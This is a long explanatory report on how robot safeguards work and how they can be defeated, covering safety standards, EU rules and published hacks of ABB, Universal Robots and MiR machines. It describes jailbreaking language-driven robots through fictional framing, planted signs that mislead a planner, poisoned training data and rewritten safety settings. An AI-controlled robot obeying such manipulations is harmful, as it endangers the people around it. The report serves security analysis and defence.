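# Can someone without robotics expertise make a robot harm a person?

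## What keeps robots from hurting people, and three ways around it

Many robots that work near people in factories, warehouses, hospitals and homes are heavy or strong enough to injure someone, so their makers and owners add safeguards. A safeguard is any device or software meant to stop a robot from hurting a person, such as a fence, an emergency stop, a speed limit, or an AI model's trained refusal of a harmful request. Whether someone without robotics expertise could get past these safeguards and make a robot harm a person depends on which safeguards the robot has and how it receives instructions.

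A traditional industrial arm repeats a fixed program inside a cage. To hurt someone with it, an outsider would have to bring a person within its reach and also control when and how it moves. In a language-driven robot, an AI model plans the actions from instructions in ordinary language, so anyone it accepts instructions from can try giving it a harmful one. Barez (2026), an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that engineers could limit the risk from an arm by mapping its path and putting a cage or a laser tripwire around it, but that nobody can build a cage around a machine that invents its plan on the spot. That is slightly too strong, because a cage would hold a language-driven arm as well as any other. But people buy such robots to move among them, which rules out keeping the robots in cages.

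This question is about physical robots in homes, workplaces and public places. It excludes chatbots, which can hurt people with bad advice, and weapons, which hurt people when they work as intended, because neither kind of harm requires getting past the safeguards discussed here.

### From an instruction to a moving arm

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes a factory robot's control system as four levels that turn an order into movement. The task level holds what the operator wants done. The action level turns it into paths for the arm, and the primitive level computes the trajectory, the exact course of each movement. The servo level then reads each joint's position, speed and torque and keeps adjusting the signal to its motor so that the joint follows the trajectory. In the ABB arm the team examined, one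 computer handled everything down to the trajectory and a second ran the servo level. A person sets the task by writing a program, or by steering the arm with the joystick on a handheld control unit, the teach pendant, and recording the positions.

A language-driven robot puts an AI model on top of this. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a typical design with a user interface, a planner, a translator and a low-level controller. If someone asks the robot to bring the medicine from the table to the nurse, the planner, a language model that may also take in camera images, breaks the request into steps such as driving, finding the object, grasping it and handing it over. The translator turns these steps into calls that the robot's own software accepts, and the controller moves the motors. Commercial products follow the same pattern. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER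 2*, from July 2026, presents a planning model that coordinates a robot's steps through control interfaces the developer declares to it.

An attacker who enters this chain at a low level bypasses the levels above it. Someone who can change the servo settings, for example, does not need to manipulate the planner, so a planner that behaves safely offers no protection.

### Three layers of safeguard

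Safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, are the safeguards closest to the motors. Engineers build them into the control system and certify them to a stated reliability. A separate circuit or computer, the safety controller, runs them and can cut power to the motors. In the ABB system, the safety controller was a board made mostly of relays and simple chips, which users could not program. The emergency stop on the teach pendant and the dead-man switch, which the operator must hold down for the arm to move in manual mode, each had a separate electrical connection to this board. Stopping the robot with either one does not involve its program or its planner, if it has one.

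Walking humanoids complicate this arrangement because they fall over when their power is cut, which is itself a hazard. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a certified safety chain built at Siemens around a Unitree G1 humanoid in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through, guarded the one open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller ordered the robot to halt, and it could not move again until a person reset the system. In Siemens's reference design for ordinary machinery, that order goes to two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power. The team instead sent it by radio to software on the robot's own computer, which told the balancing program to bring the robot to a standstill. That computer has no safety rating, and no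 dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed when the team wrote in August 2026. Stopping a humanoid therefore depends on software that an intruder might be able to change, whereas a factory arm is stopped by a physical switch.

The next layer is ordinary software, such as obstacle avoidance. The Siemens humanoid had an obstacle stop based on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, but Ding and colleagues left it out of their safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was or how independent it was of the robot's other functions. Such software may work well every day, but it often shares a computer with everything else the robot does, so an intruder who takes over that computer may gain control of the obstacle avoidance too.

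Manufacturers have also moved functions from wiring into software. Quarta and colleagues gave the example of ABB's YuMi, a collaborative robot (an industrial arm with limited speed and force, made to work beside people without a fence). Operators chose between manual and automatic mode on a software panel, instead of with the keyed switch on the caged ABB arm. Some vendors had also put the emergency stop into software or onto a wireless pendant.

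A plan check is also ordinary software, a separate program that reviews a language-driven robot's intended actions before the robot carries them out. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends two checks, a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that can block or adjust movement commands.

The last safeguard is the language model's refusal of harmful requests. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google's robot models inherit the safety training of the Gemini models they are built on, and that developers need to connect them to safety-critical lower-level controllers, depending on the hardware and surroundings. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) has the high-level planner rule out forbidden goals, the motion planner enforce feasibility and resource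 limits, and the low-level controller handle collision avoidance and stability. Each layer catches things the others miss. For example, a model may be good at recognizing harmful tasks, which a light curtain cannot do, and still swing an arm into someone's face.

Beyond refusals, Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Barez's own kettle example shows the difficulty, because the same tilt and flow of boiling water can end in a mug or on a child's hand, and a force limit allows both. A zone around the child would help only if the robot's sensors find the child, so that safeguard again depends on software that interprets the scene. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese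 slices, none of them a perfect barrier. The comparison suits accidents, which happen when holes line up by chance, but an attacker can look for holes that line up or make one.

### Persuading, misleading, disabling

Persuading a robot means wording a request so that the software controlling it issues the harmful command itself. This is usually done with a jailbreak, a request that gets an AI model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In tests by Barez and colleagues, AI-controlled robots refused a plain order to hit someone but stopped refusing when the researchers presented the request as fiction. Persuasion requires a model that interprets requests, so it doesn't work on a factory arm running a fixed program. It also leaves the other safety layers in place, so if a jailbroken arm has a certified force limit, that limit still applies.

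Misleading a robot means giving its software false facts, so that an innocent-looking order ends in harm. The model never receives a harmful request that it could refuse. Isaac Asimov described this method in fiction long before anyone could try it. His robots obey the First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* traces the law to a story of 1941. In the novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a roboticist uses law-abiding robots to commit murder. Following his instructions, a household robot detaches its own arm and hands it to a woman who is quarrelling with her husband, and she kills him with it. In another of his schemes, quoted in Bartneck's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), one robot coats an arrow without knowing that the coating is poison, and a second robot, equally unaware, gives the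 arrow to a boy. The detective concludes that the First Law should say that a robot will do nothing that *to its knowledge* will harm a human being.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as thought experiments in design and finds a related weakness in the word "human". If a robot's programmer defines the word narrowly, by height, skin colour or accent, the robot can obey the law and still hurt anyone outside the definition.

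The modern version takes no robotics expertise. Chepuri and Srivastava give the hypothetical example of a hospital robot delivering medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera picks up a printed notice saying that the station has closed and packages should go to Station 103, so the planner changes the route. A check on physical safety lets the new plan through because the robot hits nobody and breaks no speed limit. The example illustrates that a movement can be physically safe without being authorised. But medicine at the wrong station could hurt a patient, and the attack takes only a sheet of paper. Other deceptions are much harder to carry out. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, describes attackers who synchronise laser pulses with a robot's LiDAR to make it detect objects that do not exist or miss ones that do.

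The remaining way is to disable the safeguard. Engineers call this "defeating" a physical safeguard when someone does it on purpose, whatever the reason. For example, a worker who takes down a fence panel to clear jams faster has defeated the fence. Software safeguards can also be disabled. Quarta and colleagues pointed out that a controller's settings include speed limits and the characteristics of the brakes, so an intruder who can rewrite the settings may weaken those protections without going near the machine. Disabling a safeguard doesn't injure anyone by itself, because the robot still has to move and a person has to be in the way, so real attacks may combine methods.

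Some robots have no safeguard against the harm an attacker intends. If a robot arm has no means of detecting people, a person can drive it into a colleague with a joystick without overriding anything. A dead-man switch doesn't prevent this, because it protects against an operator who lets go or collapses, and this operator is holding on. The maker can repair a safeguard that an attacker has beaten, but if there was none, somebody has to invent one that stops the attacker and still allows normal work.

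### Attackers, access and expertise

Engineers distinguish safety, which is protection from accidents, from security, which is protection from deliberate harm. Feng and colleagues note that the physical result is often the same. For example, a robot can brake for an obstacle that isn't there because of a hostile laser pulse or an unlucky reflection. But safety and security use different methods. A reliability rating estimates how often parts will fail on their own, which is little help in predicting how often someone will switch them off.

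Five kinds of person might attack a robot.

| Attacker | Typical access | What the position allows |
|---|---|---|
| User or owner | At the machine, with permission | Give orders, change settings, take off guards |
| Bystander | At the machine or within radio range, without permission | Speak to the robot, put signs or objects in its view, try its wireless link |
| Insider, such as an employee or contractor | At the machine or over the workplace network | Use legitimate controls, plug into the controller, exploit knowledge of routines |
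| Remote attacker | Over a network | Break into the robot, its controller or a linked service |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Through parts, updates or training data | Alter the robot before or after delivery |

Access is the contact an attacker has with a robot, and the table divides it into four grades: at the machine, within radio range, over a network, and through a supplier. Quarta and colleagues name the robot's own operator as the simplest and most common physical attacker, and they rate a contractor who can plug a device into the controller as strictly more powerful than someone on the network. An attacker working through a supplier can poison training data or compromise an update to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model that a chosen signal sets off later, perhaps in a building the attacker has never visited.

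An attack can require no expertise, general technical skill, or specialist skill in robots or security. A person with general technical skill can follow a manual and run existing software tools but could not find a new flaw in a robot controller. In its study of a factory robot, Quarta's team assumed a specialist attacker who knew how such machines are built and could work out how the software functions by taking it apart, but it did not assume inside knowledge. The team learned most of what it needed from free documentation, and some vendors let anyone download the controller's software. An attacker could also practice on a second-hand arm of the same model, which cost between $13,000 and $28,950 with an outdated controller.

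Finding a weakness can take far more skill than reusing it. Once a specialist has turned a flaw into a ready-made program, someone with general technical skills may be able to run it, and a jailbreak that took a research team weeks to find might need only copying and pasting. Any claim that an attack was easy therefore has to specify who it was easy for, and whether that means finding the weakness or reusing it.

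## What safety engineering assumes about deliberate tampering

Engineers calculate the rating of a certified emergency stop or speed limit from data on wear, faulty parts and self-tests. The calculation does not account for someone deliberately trying to make the safeguard fail. In *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (2021), Zhu, Rass and colleagues noted that the rules on robot safety were very strict but did not yet require any security measures. Standards bodies and the European Union have since added some security requirements.

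### How a safety function gets its rating

Certification starts with a risk assessment. The maker describes what the robot is for and how people might misuse it, lists the ways it could injure someone, and estimates how likely and serious each injury would be. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, the maker should first remove hazards by design if possible, then add safeguards against those that remain, and rely on warnings and training only for the rest.

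The standard ISO 13849 provides a scale of reliability for safeguards that depend on the control system, from performance level a, the lowest, to e. An engineer determines the required level by considering whether an injury would be serious, how often people come near the danger and whether they could get out of the way. A robot needs safeguards at level d if it could seriously injure people who are often near it but have some chance of stepping clear.

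Each level corresponds to a range of PFHd, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous when it leaves the safety function unable to act, so a fault that needlessly stops the robot does not count. At level d, the rate must be between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Designers achieve this with durable parts, self-tests that detect faults, and redundancy. In an ISO 13849 category 3 design, typically two channels can each cut the power, so a single fault does not disable the function. A category 2 design has one channel, which the system tests at intervals.

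ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used to require level d with category 3 by default. The 2025 edition, whose first part is ISO's *Robotics* (2025), relaxed this. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of control systems, previewed the change, which lets a robot do without the second channel if the failure rate stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an engineer who sat on the committee explains that this limit is in the better half of the level d range, beyond what engineers generally thought a single channel could achieve. A single-channel design can still meet it if its parts average 62 years before a dangerous failure and its self-tests catch 90% of such failures.

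The new edition also divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. Most industrial robots fall into Class II, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), and the software vendor SYSGO gives level d as the expected minimum for that class. KAN, a German occupational safety body, argued in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* that the level should follow from a risk assessment in each case rather than a fixed minimum.

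A robot that works one shift runs for about 2,000 hours a year. At the upper limit of level d, the chance that a given safety function fails dangerously during the year is 0.000001 × 2,000 = 0.002, or one in 500.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Chance in a year of 2,000 hours | Average time to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of level d) | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ (new threshold for a single channel) | 0.09% | about 1,130 years |
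| 10⁻⁷ (lower limit of level d) | 0.02% | 5,000 years |

A dangerous failure can injure someone only if the safety function is needed while it is out of action. But a robot that runs around the clock reaches the 500-year figure in about 114 years. KEBA put the number of industrial robots in use at almost 3.5 million. If each worked one shift and a given safety function failed at the upper-limit rate, that function would fail dangerously about 7,000 times a year worldwide.

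### What the failure rate leaves out

The design features that earn a good rating do little against a person who changes the settings. If someone raises the speed limit in the safety settings, both channels of a redundant controller enforce the new limit, and the self-tests detect no fault because every part is working. The calculated failure rate stays at one in a million per hour, although the speed limit no longer protects anyone.

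Zhu and colleagues describe a demonstrated attack on a mobile robot that carries goods around factories. Its laser scanners were connected to a safety controller that cut power to the motors if something came too close. An attacker within radio range could get in through the robot's own wireless network and replace the controller's safety program, because nobody had changed the default passwords. After that, the robot still detected obstacles but did not stop for them. The same method could disable the emergency stop. Robots of this type can carry up to 250 kg. The manufacturer acknowledged the weakness and fixed it. Zhu and colleagues do not say how long the attack took or what it cost, but they call today's robots easy prey "even for less skilled attackers".

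Safety and security engineers also calculate risk differently. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual safety formula as likelihood times severity. Security risk is threat times access times impact, so it depends on who wants to do harm and how close they can get, which can't be read from a relay's data sheet.

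Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in a hundred chance each year that somebody tampers successfully with a robot's safety program. Adding random failures at the upper limit of level d brings the total to about 0.012. Using parts that are ten times as reliable would lower it only to about 0.0102. Better hardware hardly helps once tampering is the more likely cause of failure, and the certificate covers only random failures, which are the smaller risk in this example.

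One approach, recommended in the technical report IEC TR 63069 and cited by Gleirscher and colleagues, is for security engineers to set up a protected perimeter and for safety engineers to do their analysis inside it. The failure calculations are then valid only while the perimeter holds, and the mobile robot's perimeter was a default password.

Safety engineers consider some deliberate acts, which they call "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Union's regulation defines this as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A worker who takes down a guard to save time is a clear example. The definition is a poor fit for someone who wants to injure a colleague, because that person would not be discouraged by the usual remedies, which are to make the safeguard less of a nuisance or to print a warning.

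### Wired and programmable safety controllers

A remote attacker cannot alter a wired emergency stop. Pressing the button opens a contact. This cuts the current to a relay, which cuts power to the motors. In the ABB factory robot described earlier, this circuit ran through a board that users could not program. A person can still defeat such a circuit, sometimes with very little expertise, but only at the machine itself, and the alteration stays there for an inspector to find.

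A programmable safety controller has to receive its program and settings through some connection, which an attacker may be able to use. Makers accept this risk because relays cannot do everything modern robots need. In speed and separation monitoring, for example, the robot slows down as a person approaches, which requires a computer to compare distances and speeds continuously. Software also lets a factory redraw a safety zone on a screen, without rewiring, when it rearranges a production line. These functions make it possible to remove the fence, so the robots that work closest to people tend to depend most on software.

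The committee engineer in ELE Times makes a reliability argument for software and electronics too, pointing out that semiconductors can be far more reliable than older mechanical parts and can test themselves more often. The engineer adds that in complex equipment, design errors are a bigger worry than random breakdowns. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses deliberate tampering by an intruder.

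When a safety function moves into software, someone can tamper with it without being near the robot. The tampering may also leave no visible trace, since a changed number in a settings file looks like any other number. An intruder can load the same altered program onto every robot of the same model that the network reaches. Other industrial equipment faces this danger too. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Makers can recover some of the lost protection with digital signatures on safety programs, or with a physical key switch that blocks changes until someone at the machine turns it.

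Safety messages sent over a network have a similar weakness. The new ISO 10218 includes requirements for these messages, mainly for what engineers call a black channel, in which the devices at each end check every message instead of relying on the network between them. They typically use checksums, counters and time limits, which work well against interference and lost data. A checksum alone does not stop a forger, who can calculate a correct one for a false message.

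### What the rules now require

The foreword to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 lists cybersecurity among the main changes, "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The first part grew from 50 pages to 95, according to ANSI, the American standards institute, but its design clause on cybersecurity takes up less than a page. Another clause covers what the instruction handbook must say about it, and the second part, for companies that install robots, has its own clause. ELE Times reports that makers now have to carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on security standards, and says the committee is preparing further guidance because the information in ISO 10218 is limited.

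For the details, ISO 10218 refers to IEC TS 63074, a 2023 specification on security threats to the control systems that run safety functions. It refers in turn to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, which grades protection by the attacker it should withstand. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate ones by people with simple means and generic skills. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers with specialist skills, with greater resources at level 4. Performance levels don't grade resistance to attackers, so a robot with safety functions at level d could still be open to tampering by anyone who can follow a manual.

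The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, turns some of this into law. The European Union has not postponed it. The consolidated text of May 2026 keeps that date, and Mittelstand Cafe's *Neue Maschinenverordnung* (2026), a German notice to companies published on 30 October, still tells them to prepare for 2027.

Its clause on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker has to identify the software and data on which the machine's safety depends and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine also has to show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in that software or its configuration, legitimate or not. A separate clause requires control systems to withstand,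 where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". If these rules had applied to the mobile robot with the default passwords, its maker would have had trouble complying.

But the regulation contains no equivalent of a performance level for tampering. The words "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave manufacturers to decide which attackers to plan for. It is also unclear whether "third parties" includes employees or the robot's owner. Manufacturers would normally show that they comply by following the European version of ISO 10218-1, but it was written for the old directive, and its table of correspondences has no entry for protection against corruption.

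The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law, addresses tampering by regulating the security of product software. It covers most products with digital elements, including consumer goods, and requires makers to deliver them with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. As adopted, the act requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet its main requirements from 11 December 2027. Regular fixes will be a change for factories because, as Zhu and colleagues observe, owners want industrial robots to run without interruption and makers do not commonly supply updates.

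The EU has postponed its rules on AI in machinery. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, gives AI systems built into machinery until 2 August 2028 to comply. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* says instead that the amendment removed machinery from the act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. On either account, robot makers have no high-risk obligations under the AI Act before August 2028.

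In the United States, the industry association A3 has adopted the new ISO text as a national standard, which is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

### Where walking and language-driven robots fall outside

ISO 10218 covers robots in workplaces that exclude the public. It does not apply to consumer products, medical and healthcare robots, or service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes mobility hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so it omits much of what makes a walking robot dangerous. The Machinery Regulation is broader but excludes many household appliances, and it is unclear from the text whether a humanoid sold for housework counts as one. Neither the standard nor the regulation applies to robots that people already own, unless somebody substantially modifies them.

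The reasoning behind failure rates also works less well for walking robots. On a factory arm, many faults in the power supply or the computer end with the motors off, which is usually the safe state. To stop safely, a humanoid may need its battery, motors, sensors and balancing program to keep working for a few more seconds. Any credible failure rate for its emergency stop would have to include failures in all of them.

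The tampering clauses don't cover jailbreaking, the easiest attack on a language-driven robot. A jailbreak changes none of the maker's files, so there is no corrupted software to detect and perhaps no intervention to record. The attacker may also be the robot's owner, with full permission to give it orders.

It is hard to certify that a robot will refuse harmful requests. To show with 95% confidence that a constant failure rate is below one in a million per hour, a tester needs about three million hours without a failure, or 1,500 robots working one shift for a year. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request that came up during the test. An attacker chooses the wording, and a phrase that works on one robot can work on another. Feng and colleagues add that text-based guardrails alone do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot and its surroundings.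 They cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, as a step towards joining the two fields, but a technical report sets no requirements.

The Machinery Regulation requires a stricter approval procedure for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A maker can avoid this by giving the language model no safety function and leaving the certified limits to a conventional controller. That is probably the better design, but it means nobody has to certify the model's decisions.

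### The makers' case and the critics' case

Robot makers have a good argument for the existing system, which is that certified speed and force limits still hold after a jailbreak succeeds. The new ISO 10218 sets stricter requirements for these limits. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions in the standard's first part, up from a few in 2011. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who led the working group, says in Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* that the aim was for innovation and safety to "go hand in hand". The industry has also begun to discuss newer machines. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) lists humanoids, four-legged robots and the Cyber Resilience Act among the conference's topics.

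The makers also cite cost. The specialists at KEBA warn that developing and certifying a safety system can take several years, and that small and medium-sized robot suppliers will not be able to maintain their own cybersecurity. The engineer in ELE Times expects that allowing a single channel will make robots cheaper and more capable, so more companies will adopt them.

Critics reply that the system is built for robots whose work can be described in advance. Barez argues that no factory bench test can predict what a model trained on the internet will do with an unfamiliar object in a messy room, and that product liability law is untested on such cases. An essay in Social Europe criticises the lack of accountability and gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver find out why. The essay slightly overstates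 its case in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations comparable to the AI Act's, because the regulation includes an approval procedure for self-evolving safety systems. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, which partly addresses the complaint.

Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI, and a certified limit in a separate safety controller is such a layer, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much harm it can prevent. ISO 10218 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, with its tool and task, can be shown to be suitable for working beside people. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise note that the process or the tool often poses a greater threat than the robot. In a factory, the company that installs the arm assesses the welding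 torch or gripper once, and the job stays the same. A language-driven robot can pick up a knife because someone asks for one, but its force limit is still the one an engineer chose for an empty gripper.

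## Security tests of factory robots

Since 2017, several teams have tried to break into widely sold factory robots, and every team gained control of at least part of the system it attacked. The danger depended largely on whether the intruder could also rewrite the safety functions.

### The ABB arm and its wired safety board

Quarta and colleagues, from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, attacked an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that lifts 6 kg and has to work inside a cage. The arm, controller, cage, cabling, compressed air and installation cost about $75,000. The team wanted to know what an attacker could do with network access to the controller but no valid login. They did not study how the attacker would get onto the network.

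The software contained a built-in password that owners could not change, and programming errors that the team called textbook cases. The controller lacked the defences that make such errors hard to exploit on an ordinary computer, and it did not check that new software came from ABB. The team combined flaws to take over both the computer that plans the arm's movements and the teach pendant, and kept control after a restart.

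The paper describes five classes of attack that an intruder can then carry out. The intruder can alter the settings that make the motors follow a path, falsify the calibration data the controller uses to locate each joint, or rewrite the robot's work program. The intruder can also change the robot's state without the operator's knowledge, for example from manual to automatic mode, or show the operator a false state without changing the real one.

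The team demonstrated two of these attacks on the arm. First they halved one motion setting for the first joint and programmed a straight movement. The arm strayed by less than 2 mm, which can ruin a workpiece but is unlikely to hurt a bystander. A bad weld in a car body could still injure somebody much later. Then they altered the pendant's display so that it showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who trusted the display might walk up to an arm that an intruder could start at any moment. The team also prepared false calibration data meant to drive the joints past their limits, but did not start the robot with them. A technician who operated the arm checked the files and confirmed that they would damage it.

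None of these attacks changed the wired safety board, which users could not program. In *Breaking… the laws of robotics*, an account from their laboratory, NECST in Milan, the researchers wrote that the safeguards required by standards keep the operator safe even when the display is false. In the paper, however, they wrote that an operator who believes the motors are off will react too slowly to a sudden movement. These statements can both be true, because the wired stop still works but somebody has to press it in time, and the person in danger is inside the cage.

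The team was more worried about ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage. Because its operators chose between manual and automatic mode on the pendant's screen, an intruder who controlled the pendant might be able to switch modes and move the arms at full speed next to someone who thought the robot was in manual mode. The team had no YuMi to test, so they inferred this from reading its software, which was almost the same as the software they had already broken into. They recommended wiring a switch to the controller and requiring the operator to use it before any critical change of state.

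### Safety functions an intruder can rewrite

Collaborative robots depend on limits that people set. On arms made by the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, the company that installs the robot uses the control software to set the maximum force, speed and momentum and to define virtual planes that the arm may not cross. It protects these settings with a password.

In 2017 the security company IOActive reported that an intruder on the same network could bypass the password. Its researcher combined six flaws in the software of the UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms to change the safety limits, remove the safety planes and disable emergency buttons and sensors. He could then move the arm at any chosen speed. Installers often write a checksum of the safety settings on the robot so that later changes can be detected, but the altered settings passed that check.

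IOActive's argument that the attack could injure someone relies on a study from the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, which concluded that the UR5 has more than enough force to fracture a skull even at slow speeds. IOActive published a video of an arm swinging wildly, but the technical account describes a demonstration in the maker's simulator, which was running the control program from a real robot. This is good evidence about the software but weaker evidence about what a real arm would do to a person next to it.

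*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis by Mayoral-Vilches (2025), describes a later test on a real UR3 arm. To show how badly the arm was protected, his team wrote ransomware that locked the robot, encrypted its work programs, displayed a message on the pendant and disabled the default safety configuration. The team could install it over the network or by plugging a USB stick into the pendant. The ransomware was designed for extortion, and the team did not use it to make the arm dangerous, but Mayoral-Vilches notes that a less scrupulous group could. The team did not release the code.

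Researchers used default passwords to replace the safety program on the MiR100, the mobile factory robot described earlier, so that it no longer stopped for obstacles. Taurer, Breiling and colleagues (2019) first reported this attack in *Case study*. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), an entry in Spain's public vulnerability database, explains that this is worse than an obvious malfunction because the robot still navigates normally, which makes the change hard to notice before something happens. People who work near such a robot have also learned that it stops for them. Zhu and colleagues infer the risk of injury from the weight the robot can carry, not from a collision test.

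Mayoral-Vilches took apart a MiR100 robot and found that its safety controller and main computer, though separate, were connected to the same wireless access point, so anyone who could join the network could reach both. His group put an ordinary industrial firewall between them, which blocked one of the known flaws without changing the robot's software.

Changing one password would also have prevented the attack. According to MiR's *PSA-002* (2021), an intruder who exploits the default Wi-Fi password cannot affect the emergency stop without the safety controller's password as well. Default accounts on the robot's web interface also let someone take control of the robot but leave the emergency stop working, according to MiR's *PSA-003*.

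When Mayoral-Vilches opened the UR3, he also found that its safety logic ran on an NXP microcontroller. NXP states in the data sheet that its products are not designed or warranted for safety-critical systems, and he concluded that the arm's safety functions might not be reliable. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because such disclaimers limit the manufacturer's liability, and the same data sheet lists industrial automation and motor control among the chip's uses. Redundancy and self-tests can also make up for the limits of ordinary parts. The newer UR3e uses a type of chip common in automotive safety systems, which he considered a much better choice.

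### Reaching the robot through the factory

All the network attacks above start with an intruder who can already communicate with the robot. In a factory that separates its networks, gaining that access may be the hard part.

*Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues, 2020) describes a red-team exercise, a simulated attack with a fixed goal. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is free software that lets the parts of a robot system exchange messages, and ROS-Industrial adapts it to factory robots. The team simulated a production line with six identical Universal Robots arms. They divided its network into five levels, as American and international security guidelines recommend, and hardened the computers that commanded the arms against attack. Then they tried to take control of the ROS network and, through it, the robots.

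They assumed the attacker had already broken into a developer's computer in the office part of the network. The first attack started from that computer and exploited a flaw in a core ROS package to take over the central control station, which the network's internal barriers allowed to communicate with the other stations. The second attack flooded the connections between stations, and the third placed the attacker between two stations to read and alter their messages. Each of these three attacks let them control or disrupt five of the six robots. The fourth attack started at an unprotected robot controller inside the factory and worked outwards into the ROS network.

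Three of the six controllers ran a protection product called the Robot Immune System. Two of those robots were compromised anyway, because the harmful commands came from control stations that the product had learned to trust. The third did not take commands through ROS. The paper's text says the team could not compromise it, but the summary table lists all six robots as affected by the fourth attack. The paper does not explain the difference.

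The exercise provides little evidence about injury. The team excluded physical damage to the robots from its scope and does not report changing any arm's force or speed limits. If those limits held, a robot taking an intruder's commands through ROS would still move slowly and stop on contact.

Real factories may be easier to enter than this one. Quarta and colleagues examined a type of router that factories use to give robot makers remote access for maintenance, and found a serious flaw that let an outsider read its configuration. Its manufacturer, eWON, fixed the flaw. Vera Mens, a researcher at the security company Claroty, told SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks around collaborative robots are generally not open to the public but often lack internal barriers, so gaining initial access "may not be difficult".

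### What the makers repaired, and where the products stand

ABB had the most orderly response. It confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated them, and published an advisory early enough for owners to update before the paper came out. Some weaknesses were hard to remove without breaking the controller's startup process. ABB defended one weakness as intentional. The controller stored users' passwords in a form that anyone with the file could read, and ABB told the researchers that the login system was mainly meant to prevent staff mistakes.

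Universal Robots was slower to fix its flaws. IOActive reported them in January 2017, and they were still unpatched when it published the details. Rethink Robotics, another maker of collaborative robots, did fix the flaws IOActive found in its product, according to SecurityWeek. Mayoral-Vilches writes that Universal Robots' representatives said some months later that they had applied patches, but that he could find no public information about them. When his team tested a UR3, they could still exploit several of the old flaws. The team presented the ransomware at an industry conference in December 2019, after the company had not answered their reports. Universal Robots' representatives replied that the robot was designed to be open.

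That reply has some merit, because customers and partner companies want to write their own software for these arms. But it does not justify leaving the safety settings exposed. The company warns in its instructions that anyone who changes a safety parameter has to treat the robot as a new system and repeat the risk assessment.

By 2026 Universal Robots handled such reports differently. On 11 May it disclosed in *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) that anyone who could reach one service on its newer arms over the network could run commands on the robot's computer without logging in. It thanked Mens for finding the flaw and offered a software update that removes it. Three days later the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the flaw in *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026). The attack works only if the owner has switched the service on, and CISA had received no reports of real attacks when the company published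 its disclosure. Universal Robots' website now presents security as part of its product design.

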